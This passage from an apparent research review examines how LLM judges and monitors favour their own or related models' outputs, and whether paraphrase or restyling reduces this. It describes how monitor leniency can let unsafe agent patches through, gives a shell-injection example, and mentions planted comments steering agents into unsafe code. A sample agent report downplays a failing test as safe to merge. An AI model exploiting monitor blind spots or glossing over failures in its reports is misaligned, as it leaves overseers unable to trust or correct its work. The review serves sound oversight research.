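*S* is the average human score for the answer. β(*j*) measures how closely the judge follows human opinion, and δ(*j*) measures how generously it scores overall. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ(*j*) is the judge's self-preference. "Relative" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family *F* wrote the answer, so λ(*F*) is the family preference. The remaining terms are a constant α, an adjustment η(*d*) for each of the six qualities, and random error ε. If λ is 0.02 and people consider two answers equally good, the judge will on average score an answer from another model in its family 0.02 higher than one from a model outside it.

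The Claude and GPT judges gave other models in their family higher scores than the human scores warranted, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. When those two older models were judges, they showed almost no preference for their own answers but still favoured other models in their family, so a test for self-preference alone would have missed this bias.

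The effects were small in absolute terms, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, where a shift of 0.02 can change which of two strong models ranks higher. The team counted an effect as significant if its 90% confidence interval excluded zero, a looser standard than the usual 95%.

The equation has no term for the model that wrote the answer. If every judge, whatever its family, scored answers higher for Claude's formatting than people did, the regression would count this as family preference in the Claude judges, although a column comparison would show no difference between them and the other judges. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly answer this objection by rerunning the analysis with reference scores from judges in an outside family instead of from people. Those judges would presumably share any general preference for Claude's style, and the Claude and GPT judges still showed substantial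 family preference.

### Rubrics and image captions

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges can favour their own family even when they check answers against a list of specific criteria. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, Gemma judges tended to overestimate other Gemma models. The bias was strongest in the four-billion-parameter Gemma, which overestimated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias.

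Judges that work with images show a similar but less clear pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions, both with and without human captions for reference, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They rescaled each judge's scores to the same average and spread to remove differences in strictness, then did the same for the scores each model's captions received to remove differences in quality. A positive adjusted score means a judge rated a model's captions higher than the other judges did, as in a column comparison.

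Four of the 12 models use a version of Qwen as their language component, including Molmo, which comes from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. Each of the four judged the other three, giving 12 results, nine of which were positive. If each result were a coin toss, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the Qwen-based group had the second-highest number of positive results among the 495 possible groups of four models.

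LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, favoured two of its successors by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. One successor reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that links its image and language parts, and the other builds on data that a LLaVA model generated, so these models share more than a family name. Yet Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, so models can favour each other without sharing a family name. Because the scores were rescaled, we can't tell from these numbers how many points a favoured caption gained on the original scale.

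### A safety benchmark with an apparent null result

The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models in any of these tests. The team gave seven models 500 prompts that carry an early risk to children, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust online. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then scored each response for risk, and the team combined the scores into a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable.

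Three of the tested models also served as judges, so the team checked whether they favoured their own families. It recalculated every model's failure rate using one judge at a time, expecting a biased judge to give its own family a lower failure rate than the other judges did. It saw no strong pattern of this kind.

This is a row comparison, and it has the weakness that Awuni's team identified. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the seven models, 58%, so a GPT-5.4 judge could be quite lenient towards its own responses and still fail them more often than any other model's.

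Krishna-Kumar and colleagues then ran a second analysis that avoids the problem. They fitted a logistic regression to 7,489 verdicts by individual judges, with separate terms for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed. The coefficient for responses from the judge's own family was −0.350 (*p* = 2 × 10⁻⁹), which means the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower. A judge with a 30% chance of flagging a response from another family would have about a 23% chance of flagging a comparable response from its own. The team calls this a modest leniency that does not substantially change the comparison between models.

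The coefficient probably measures self-preference, despite its label. The regression lists five response models: the three judges, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Five models, 500 prompts and three judges make 7,500 verdicts, almost exactly the number in the analysis. If these are the only response models, the only one from each judge's family is the judge itself. The benchmark also tested two other models from the judges' families, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The family test could be extended to these 2026 frontier models by comparing how GPT-5.4 and the other two judges treat GPT-5.5's responses, and how Opus 4.6 and the other two treat Fable 5's.

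### A Qwen judge that was harsher on Qwen

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports a clearer exception. Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compared feedback on short stories, most of it written by smaller models from the same three families. To check for bias, the team used the same column comparison as Awuni's team, on the same three model families. Gemma feedback won 3.80 percentage points more often with the Gemma judge than with the other two judges, and Llama feedback won 2.63 points more often with the Llama judge, but Qwen feedback won 2.78 points less often with the Qwen judge.

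Stahl and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the judges differed at least as much over families they had no tie to. The Gemma judge rated Llama's feedback 5.07 points lower than the other two judges did. A deviation of 2.78 points could therefore be ordinary disagreement, and so could the positive figures for Llama and Gemma.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the methods differ, as the two analyses of the child-safety benchmark show, and partly, it seems, because the model families differ. Gemma judges favoured other Gemma models in all three studies that tested this. Llama judges had the smallest lift in Awuni's experiment and showed no clear family preference in the Amazon or HealthBench results. The results for Qwen judges conflict the most.

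Part of the conflict over Qwen may come from differences in how often the judges reverse their verdicts. Awuni and colleagues count reversed verdicts as ties, so a judge that often reverses itself gives every family a score close to 0.5. Their Qwen judge reversed itself least, on 42.1% of pairs, compared with an average of 59.8% for the other three. Qwen's answers were also the strongest, so a more consistent judge would score them higher even if it didn't favour its own family. If all four judges had held the same preferences on the pairs they judged consistently, the Qwen judge would have given Qwen's answers about 0.563. This would account for roughly 1.9 of the 7.6 points.

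Steadiness has the opposite effect on a family with weak answers. In the story study, the Qwen models without extra training ranked near the bottom of the 14 systems, so a discerning Qwen judge would mark them down more than the other judges did. This could explain why Qwen's lift changed sign, but it is a conjecture. Steadiness cannot explain Gemma's result. Gemma was the least steady judge in Awuni's experiment, which should have pulled its support for every family towards 0.5. Yet it gave its own family 0.543, while the other judges gave that family 0.459.

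Half of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen systems in the story study also differed from ordinary members of their families, because Stahl and colleagues had trained them to maximise the same three measures of good feedback. Such training can make a family's text less distinctive, and a judge that responds to its family's distinctive habits would then favour that text less. Awuni and colleagues found that judges can more easily predict text from related models, which fits this explanation.

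A judge may also share its family's standards without favouring its family's work. If a developer trains a whole family to treat a certain kind of answer as safe, those models will both write such answers and approve them. The column method counts this as family preference because judges from other families apply different standards. Whether the cause is favouritism or a shared standard, a monitor passes more of its own family's work than an outside judge would.

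## Recognition and familiarity as causes of favouritism

A judge could favour an answer because it identifies the answer as its own (self-recognition) or because it finds the wording easy to predict (familiarity). Self-recognition should not bias a monitor that did not write the agent's code, but familiarity may make any monitor that finds the code predictable too lenient, whichever company made the monitor.

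### GPT-4 and its own news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues proposed the recognition explanation in 2024. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. One test asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, while the average scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were between 0.48 and 0.54.

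The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled with the correct authorship. The team reports that both models then exceeded 90% accuracy. Its detailed results, which give the average probability a model assigned to its own summary, clearly support this claim only for GPT-3.5, which scored 0.90 and 0.96 on the datasets it had trained on. No version of Llama 2 trained for recognition scored above 0.80.

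After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.48 to 0.96, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.43 to 0.97. Across all the models, preference increased roughly linearly with recognition, including in models trained on one dataset and tested on the other. When the models compared summaries from before and after fine-tuning, they slightly preferred the old ones, so the increase in both scores was not simply due to better writing.

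### Why the straight line does not prove cause

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on tasks unrelated to authorship. Some learned to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, and others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which the team took as a sign that fine-tuning itself had not distorted the result.

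The controls also allow a less favourable reading. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer summary on CNN/DailyMail, its recognition score fell to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19, though it had learned nothing about authorship. Presumably it kept picking the longer summary whatever it was asked, and its own summaries were usually shorter. The prompts for length, authorship and preference are worded almost identically, and each asks for a "1" or a "2". If training on length can change a model's answers about preference, training on authorship can too. The straight-line relationship between recognition and preference may then show only that a model answers similar questions in the same way.

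The untrained Llama 2 fits this reading. It could barely identify its own summaries, but on XSUM its answers about authorship and preference correlated at 0.73 across individual pairs, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5. The two answers can therefore be strongly correlated even when a model has little ability to recognise its own text.

Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that a model might recognise its own summaries by their length, which would make length the means of recognition rather than a rival explanation. They also say that their experiments cannot fully establish causation and that they had no independent ratings of the summaries' quality. The re-analysis by Roytburg's team does not settle whether GPT-4 has any harmful self-preference on this task that recognition could explain.

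The most direct evidence for recognition comes from a simpler experiment, in which the team labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's support for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so with swapped labels most of its support went to the summary labelled as its own. GPT-3.5's support for its own summary fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The effect was much smaller on CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-4's support fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's support hardly changed on either dataset.

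Swapping the labels does not change the texts, so familiarity cannot explain the reversal. But the name "GPT-4" may also suggest quality, and a judge that responds to a name may be unable to identify an unsigned text. The code a monitor reads usually has no author's name on it.

### Newer models rarely identify their own text

Later researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B succeeded on several recognition tasks, while the base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, did poorly. The two researchers also isolated a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make it claim or deny having written a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence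 from Davidson's team, whose models picked the answer they rated best, whoever had written it.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest negative result on self-recognition. It tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on stories, essays and technical explanations written by those ten models. Each model was asked whether it had written a given text. A model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time, because the other nine had written 90% of the texts. No model did better than that, and average accuracy was 82.1% for texts of about 100 words and 72.3% for texts of about 500 words.

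The models did no better when they had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often linked good writing with these families. Like those in Davidson's experiment, these models seem to have judged the quality of a text when asked who wrote it.

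Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, but their test counts only the answers a model gives. In 2024, when GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it almost always denied having written the summary, yet it assigned a higher probability to "yes" when the summary was its own. A count of yes and no answers would not have shown this difference. GPT-5's answers may have been skewed towards denial in a similar way, since in one case its reasoning was that it should not claim authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress claims of authorship.

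### What a model treats as its own

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) found that a model can attribute to itself a much wider range of text than it wrote. The study gave Llama 3.1 70B about 30 one-sentence news summaries from each of several sources. The model put the probability that it had written a summary at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for those written by people. But the probability was about as high for summaries from the base version of Llama and from other instruction-tuned models.

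The model also failed to recognise some of its own text. Asked to judge in its ordinary role, it gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the summaries it produced when told to act as a librarian, but 0.05 for those it produced as a pirate. It therefore seems to distinguish the usual style of an AI assistant from other styles, rather than its own work from that of other models. This evidence comes from one model and short texts, but it suggests that a judge could mistake an answer from another developer's model for its own.

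The experiment also shows that a model can be familiar with a text without identifying it as its own. Llama can predict famous texts it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, almost word for word, yet it correctly classified them as not its own.

A model may also react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had the lowest entropy, meaning it was least uncertain about the next word, when it read its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show it. When the researchers asked models directly whether someone had replaced the start of their response, the models could tell, but they used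 a different internal mechanism.

G. and Lindsey trace part of the drop in uncertainty to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming word is. On this account, apparent recognition is partly familiarity. They did not test whether lower uncertainty leads to a better grade.

### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability given what came before. Researchers measure familiarity by the mean log-probability, which is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. If a judge gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, and their mean is −1.39. Text with a mean closer to zero is more predictable to the judge.

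Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability, so here it is *e*^1.39, or about 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given each word a probability of 0.5, the mean log-probability would have been −0.69 and the perplexity 2.

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it tends to choose words it assigns high probability. Models with similar training assign similar probabilities, so a related model's text should also be fairly predictable. Familiarity could therefore explain both self-preference and family preference, while strict self-recognition explains only self-preference.

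### Do judges reward predictable text?

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) made the first strong case that familiarity causes favouritism. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often a judge and human readers chose each answer. The difference in perplexity affected every judge's verdicts more than the human ones. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained one of the judge's own answers from those that did not. In both groups, judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more than human readers did. Recognition cannot explain this result for pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own.

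Predictability is only one influence on a verdict. *Fairness or Fluency?* compared the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter judge with the perplexity of answers in English and Chinese. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. Even when an English and a Chinese answer were equally predictable, the judge tended to prefer the English one.

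Awuni and colleagues extended the analysis from a judge's own text to text from its model family. They recorded the mean log-probability per token that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The mean was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, so judges gave a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

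The team then tested how much of the family preference is associated with this difference. They fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support for an answer from whether the answer came from the judge's own model family, controlling for quality, style and length. The family coefficient was 0.299, enough to raise a judge's support from 50% to about 57%. Adding the difference in log-probability between the two answers reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, enough to raise support from 50% to about 53%. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

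Awuni and colleagues call this result descriptive, not causal. A single feature of the training could make a family's text both more predictable to the judge and more highly rated. For instance, if a developer trains its models to begin with a direct answer, those models will assign such openings a higher probability and also rate them more highly. Predictability may also reflect a quality that deserves a higher rating. And in this kind of regression, adding a variable can change a coefficient even if that variable does not mediate the effect.

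The remaining 39% does not establish a second cause either, because it could still come from familiarity. The team measured familiarity on only the first 400 characters, perhaps 70 words, and controlling for an imperfect measure of familiarity removes only part of its effect.

### Testing both explanations on the same judges

The appendix to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests recognition and familiarity side by side in nine open models. The researchers measured how often each judge passed work that had failed a requirement. They divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

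On programming problems with automatic tests, the ratio for the judge's own code was 1.88 when the judge identified the code as its own and 0.72 when it did not. The gap was smaller on health conversations, where the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to tell apart.

To test familiarity, the researchers compared only the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1. It did on the writing instructions (0.94) and nearly did on the health conversations (1.03), but on the programming problems it was still 1.48. The comparison is coarse, since a judge's own code may be the most predictable even within that quarter.

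The recognition result could also arise if judges claim to have written whatever looks good to them, as in the experiments by Davidson's and Bai's teams. A judge would then tend both to pass faulty code that looks correct and to claim it, so its good opinion of the code would cause the claim of authorship instead of following from it. Pombal and colleagues asked the judges whether they had written each output, so they could check this by measuring how lenient a judge is towards code that it wrongly claims.

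Other comparisons could separate the explanations more cleanly:

| What the judge reads | Prediction if recognition is the cause | Prediction if familiarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, labelled as another model's | Less favouritism | No change |
| Another model's unpredictable text, labelled as the judge's own | Favouritism | No favouritism |
| Another model's predictable text, which the judge correctly disclaims | No favouritism | Favouritism |
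| Its own text in less predictable words, of equal quality and labelled as its own | No change | Less favouritism |

The swapped labels on XSUM support the recognition column, and the pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own support the familiarity column. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. Awuni and colleagues recommend an experiment like the one in the last row, which varies predictability while holding quality fixed. A reader of the forum post by Panickssery and colleagues suggested that a judge might also work out its own answer and mark the candidate against it, which would favour related models that make the same mistakes.

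### What this means for a monitor from another developer

The family preference that Awuni's team found suggests that using a sibling of the agent as the monitor would not be enough to prevent favouritism. If a model treats all assistant-like text as its own, as Llama did in G.'s experiment, even a monitor from another company might favour the agent's work. Some models also misidentify themselves. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude half the time when Bai and colleagues asked what it was.

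Recognition is probably weaker in monitoring than in the experiments with pairs, because a monitor usually sees a single action. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models a single summary, only GPT-4 could still tell its own summaries from others with any reliability.

If familiarity causes favouritism, switching to a monitor from another developer should help to the extent that the agent's work is less predictable to the new monitor. A developer with access to the monitor's probabilities can measure this in advance by comparing the mean log-probability of the agent's past patches under several candidate monitors. Human patches to the same code would provide a baseline, since some models predict all code better than others do. The gap between families may well be smaller for code than for the open-ended answers in Awuni's experiment, because syntax and common conventions make much of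 a program predictable to any capable model.

If monitors favour text because it is familiar, some of the risk would remain whichever company trained the monitor. An unsafe patch, such as one that passes a file name straight to the command line, can follow a very common pattern, and a monitor that rewards predictable text would rate it too highly. The same monitor would be too harsh on safe code written in an unusual style, so programmers who write that way would probably face more false alarms.

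## Hiding authorship by paraphrase and style normalization

If a judge favours text it recognises or finds familiar, a developer might reduce the bias by changing the text before the judge reads it. The simplest change is to remove the author's name. A larger change is to reword the text, either by replacing a few words so that the judge cannot tell who wrote it (authorship obfuscation) or by rewriting every candidate in one common style (style normalization). Neither method changes the opinion the text expresses, so a judge may still favour an answer because it would have given the same one.

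### Removing the author's name

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested the effect of names on eight models from 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors in the United States had submitted to a medical search platform. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question. The judges did not see who had written the answers and were instructed not to try to work it out.

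The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its author places it third, the bias is +2 positions. The average bias across all judges and questions was +1.22. All eight judges favoured their own answers, with biases from +0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

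For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with each answer labelled with its true author. The average bias was +1.15 with the labels and +1.24 without them, so hiding the names did not reduce the bias in this comparison. The paper's discussion, however, takes the result to mean that hiding a model's identity removes little of the bias.

The small drop in bias when judges saw the names may not mean that they became fairer. Only Claude Opus 5's drop remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus already ranked its own answers first almost every time, so its bias had hardly any room to rise. Its bias could also have fallen because other judges ranked Opus's answers higher once they saw the name.

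Panickssery and colleagues found a much stronger effect with news summaries, but they had swapped the labels, so the labels were false. A true label may add little if the judge already responds to something in the text. Removing names from an agent's work takes little effort and does no harm, but a monitor could still favor the work afterwards.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026) changed the wording of models' answers in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on stories and magazine articles that average about 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and wrote a short reason for it. A judge then read the passage, the question, its own answer and another model's, and picked the answer it considered correct.

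The researchers had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and discarded any verdict that changed with the order. They kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so every remaining verdict was either correct or incorrect. The harmful cases were those in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

To hide authorship, the researchers had a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, choose two words in the judge's own reason and replace them with synonyms. It did not replace words such as "the" or any word that appeared in the question. A reason such as "the captain concealed the letter to protect his brother" might become "the captain hid the letter to shield his brother". The researchers left the rival's answer unchanged.

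Mahbub and Feng had first asked each judge, in a separate conversation, which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 judgments of harmful cases, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63. The correlation is strong, but recognition may not cause the preference, since a judge asked which answer it wrote may pick the one it rates as correct.

After the two-word change, the five main judges chose the rival's correct answer more often. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test on four more judges:

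| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer, before | After | Identified its own text, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvements are modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Mistral improved the most, but this is hard to attribute to reduced self-recognition because it already almost never identified its own text.

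Mahbub and Feng tested whether the judges became less likely to prefer their own answers because the synonyms made the writing worse. They showed the same pairs, before and after the change, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges changed their preferences significantly less than the judges whose own text had changed. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. The change therefore probably affected something specific to how a judge evaluates its own text.

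Reducing a judge's preference for its own answers will also make it reject some correct ones. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most, by 2.8 percentage points. Its own answer was the correct one in about 66% of its comparisons with other models, so choosing that answer less often could easily add more errors than it removed.

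There may also be less bias to remove than first reported. When Roytburg and colleagues re-tested this setup against their baseline, only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, still showed a significant preference for its own wrong answers.

### Restyling code

Mahbub and Feng also tried the idea on short programming tasks, which are closer to what a monitor reads. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and their rivals were six other models. An outside model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewrote each judge's faulty programs in a different style, for example by turning a sequence of steps into a single expression, but left the comments unchanged. The researchers ran both versions on each task's tests and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's.

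Llama 3.3 70B then chose the rival's correct program more often against five of the six rivals. Against GPT-4o, the rate rose from 39% to 50%. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three rivals and stayed the same against the other three.

Mahbub and Feng present this as further evidence for recognition, but the results do not fit that explanation well. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct program 23% of the time before the restyling and 55% afterwards, but it identified its own code about 14% of the time in both cases. Some samples are also tiny. The percentages against the smallest Llama rival match four correct verdicts out of six before the change and five out of six afterwards. The code results also lack the third-party comparison that supports the synonym test, so the restyled programs may have looked worse to any judge.

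### When only the opinion differs

Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's own words, so that both answers would read as if the judge had written them. They expected this to reduce the bias further than substituting two synonyms, but the judges became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often than they had with the original texts.

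Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief. Once the two answers have the same style, they differ mainly in the option each supports. The judge prefers the answer it agrees with, and because it would have given that answer, it also identifies it as its own. Paraphrasing can't remove this cause without changing the answer's meaning. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely would require a judge to set aside its own beliefs about what is correct, and a judge that did so could hardly assess correctness.

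Shared belief explains why the preference survived, but less clearly why it grew. If judges like their own style, rewriting the rival's answer in that style should have helped the rival. The preference may have grown because judges weaken the argument when they paraphrase an answer they disagree with, even when told to keep the meaning. The human and third-party quality checks covered small changes such as synonym replacement, but not the full paraphrases. Third-party verdicts on the paraphrased answers would show whether they had become less convincing.

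The researchers then had the judge write a reason for the rival's option and the rival write a reason for the judge's option. The judge had to choose between its own option, explained in the rival's words, and the rival's option, explained in the judge's words. The three larger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) became more likely to pick the rival's correct option, while the two smaller ones (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B) became more likely to stay with their own wrong option.

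Mahbub and Feng infer that the larger judges responded to their own writing and the smaller ones to their own beliefs. The quality of the explanations could also account for both results. Larger models tend to write better explanations, so a large judge saw the better explanation attached to the rival's option, while a small judge saw it attached to its own. Both groups would then have moved towards the better explanation, whoever wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness.

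The medical study leaves a similar question open. A model that considers a certain drug the best first treatment will recommend it, and will also give high rankings to other answers that recommend it. Doctors had not finished their own review of the answers, so the study cannot show whether such rankings reflect sound clinical opinion or favouritism.

A monitor that shares an agent's mistaken beliefs will miss the errors they cause. If both models treat passing a file name straight to the command line as normal, the monitor will accept a patch that does this, no matter how thoroughly someone has rewritten the accompanying explanation.

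### Signatures that survive rewriting

An author's style is hard to remove from a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on the original texts, compared with 20% for guessing. They then had another model rewrite the texts and retrained the classifier on the rewrites. Accuracy was still 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but summarising reduced it to 58.1%.

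Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a harder test with fewer training examples. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, one per family, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased every answer in full. In a separate treatment, a simple program removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters, and the first and last few words. The team also tested whether a classifier could distinguish two models from the same family.

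| Version of the text | Identified among eight families (chance 12.5%) | Llama 3.1 8B or 70B? (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 62.1% |
| Paraphrased | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| Stripped | 67.0% | 57.1% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | 55.9% | 54.7% |

After both treatments, the classifier could barely separate the two Llama models, but it still identified the family in the eight-way test far more often than chance. Rewriting may therefore be better at hiding which model wrote a text than at hiding the model's family. If so, it would reduce self-preference more than family preference, which is a drawback for a developer whose monitor and agent are different models from the same family.

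Classifiers and judges may respond to different features of a text. When Bai and colleagues asked models to name the author of a text, the models did no better than chance, although trained classifiers do this easily. Sun's team and Modarres's showed that rewritten text still contains enough information for a biased judge to respond to, but neither team measured judges' preferences, so their results don't show that a judge would respond to it.

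Paraphrasing may have a greater effect on familiarity. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey covering research up to 2026, paraphrasing cut the detection rate of one detector of machine-written text from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That detector relies on the probability a language model assigns to a text's words, which researchers also use to measure familiarity. A paraphrase could therefore make an agent's text much less predictable to a related monitor even if its origin remained detectable. A developer can check this by comparing the monitor's log-probabilities for the text before and after paraphrasing.

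### Formatting

Headings, bold type, lists and other markup can reveal which model wrote a text, and a developer can remove them without using a language model. When Sun and colleagues replaced every word with the same placeholder and kept only this markup, a classifier identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time.

Formatting also affects verdicts directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. Each judge's bias score was the share of its verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. The scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong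 bias preferred it 73 to 97% of the time.

Four of the five judges strongly favoured the same format, so this preference is not self-preference, but it can look like it in a study that compares a judge's heavily formatted answers with a rival's plain ones. Putting every answer in the same format before judging would remove that difference. Soumik's results support this step, although he did not test it.

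*Fairness or Fluency?* normalizes style completely, so that the two candidate texts differ only in the answer itself. A model first answers the question in its own way, and a model then rewrites both candidate answers in the style of that response. The procedure suits short factual answers, where the difference may be a single word such as "true" or "false". An agent's patch has no short answer that a developer could separate from the rest of the code.

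### What can be rewritten for a monitor

Mahbub and Feng warn that a monitor built on the same model as the agent could miss cheating, but they tested only choices between two answers. The obfuscation experiments therefore suggest methods a developer might try with a monitor, but they don't show how much those methods would lower its miss rate.

The agent's explanation of its work and its commit messages, which summarise changes for other programmers, are the easiest parts to rewrite because they are not the action itself. Comments in the code need more care. They do not affect how a program runs, but they may be evidence of what went wrong. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, for example, planted comments led agents to write unsafe patches. A rewriter might turn a suspicious instruction in such a comment into a harmless-sounding remark. A developer could rewrite only the comments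 that the agent added.

Commands, file paths, error messages and test results should reach the monitor unchanged. A single space or quotation mark can change what a command deletes.

Restyling code is riskier than it appears in the experiment with programming tasks, where a rewrite only had to produce the same output on a set of tests. Suppose the agent fixes the download bug with this line of Python:

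`os.system('cp "' + name + '" /srv/downloads/')`

The quotation marks around the name solve the problem with spaces. But the line hands the whole text to the system's command line, so a file named `$(rm -r data)` would make the server delete a folder. A model that restyles the code might produce a tidier line:

`subprocess.run(["cp", name, "/srv/downloads/"])`

Suppose an agent writes a line that copies a file through the command line, which is unsafe for some unusual file names, and a paraphraser replaces it with a line that doesn't use the command line. Both versions copy files with ordinary names, so both would pass the usual tests. The monitor would approve the safe version, and the unsafe original would go into the main code. An automatic formatter that changes only spacing and line breaks avoids this danger if it preserves the program's structure, but it leaves the agent's choice of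 names and methods in place.

### An agent's report before and after normalization

The agent might submit the patch with this report:

> I fixed the download bug! File names with spaces were splitting into separate arguments. Following the maintainer's recommendation in `export.py`, I now pass the quoted name straight to the command line. 13 of 14 download tests pass. The failure (`test_symlink`) looks unrelated, so this should be safe to merge.

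A normalized version could read:

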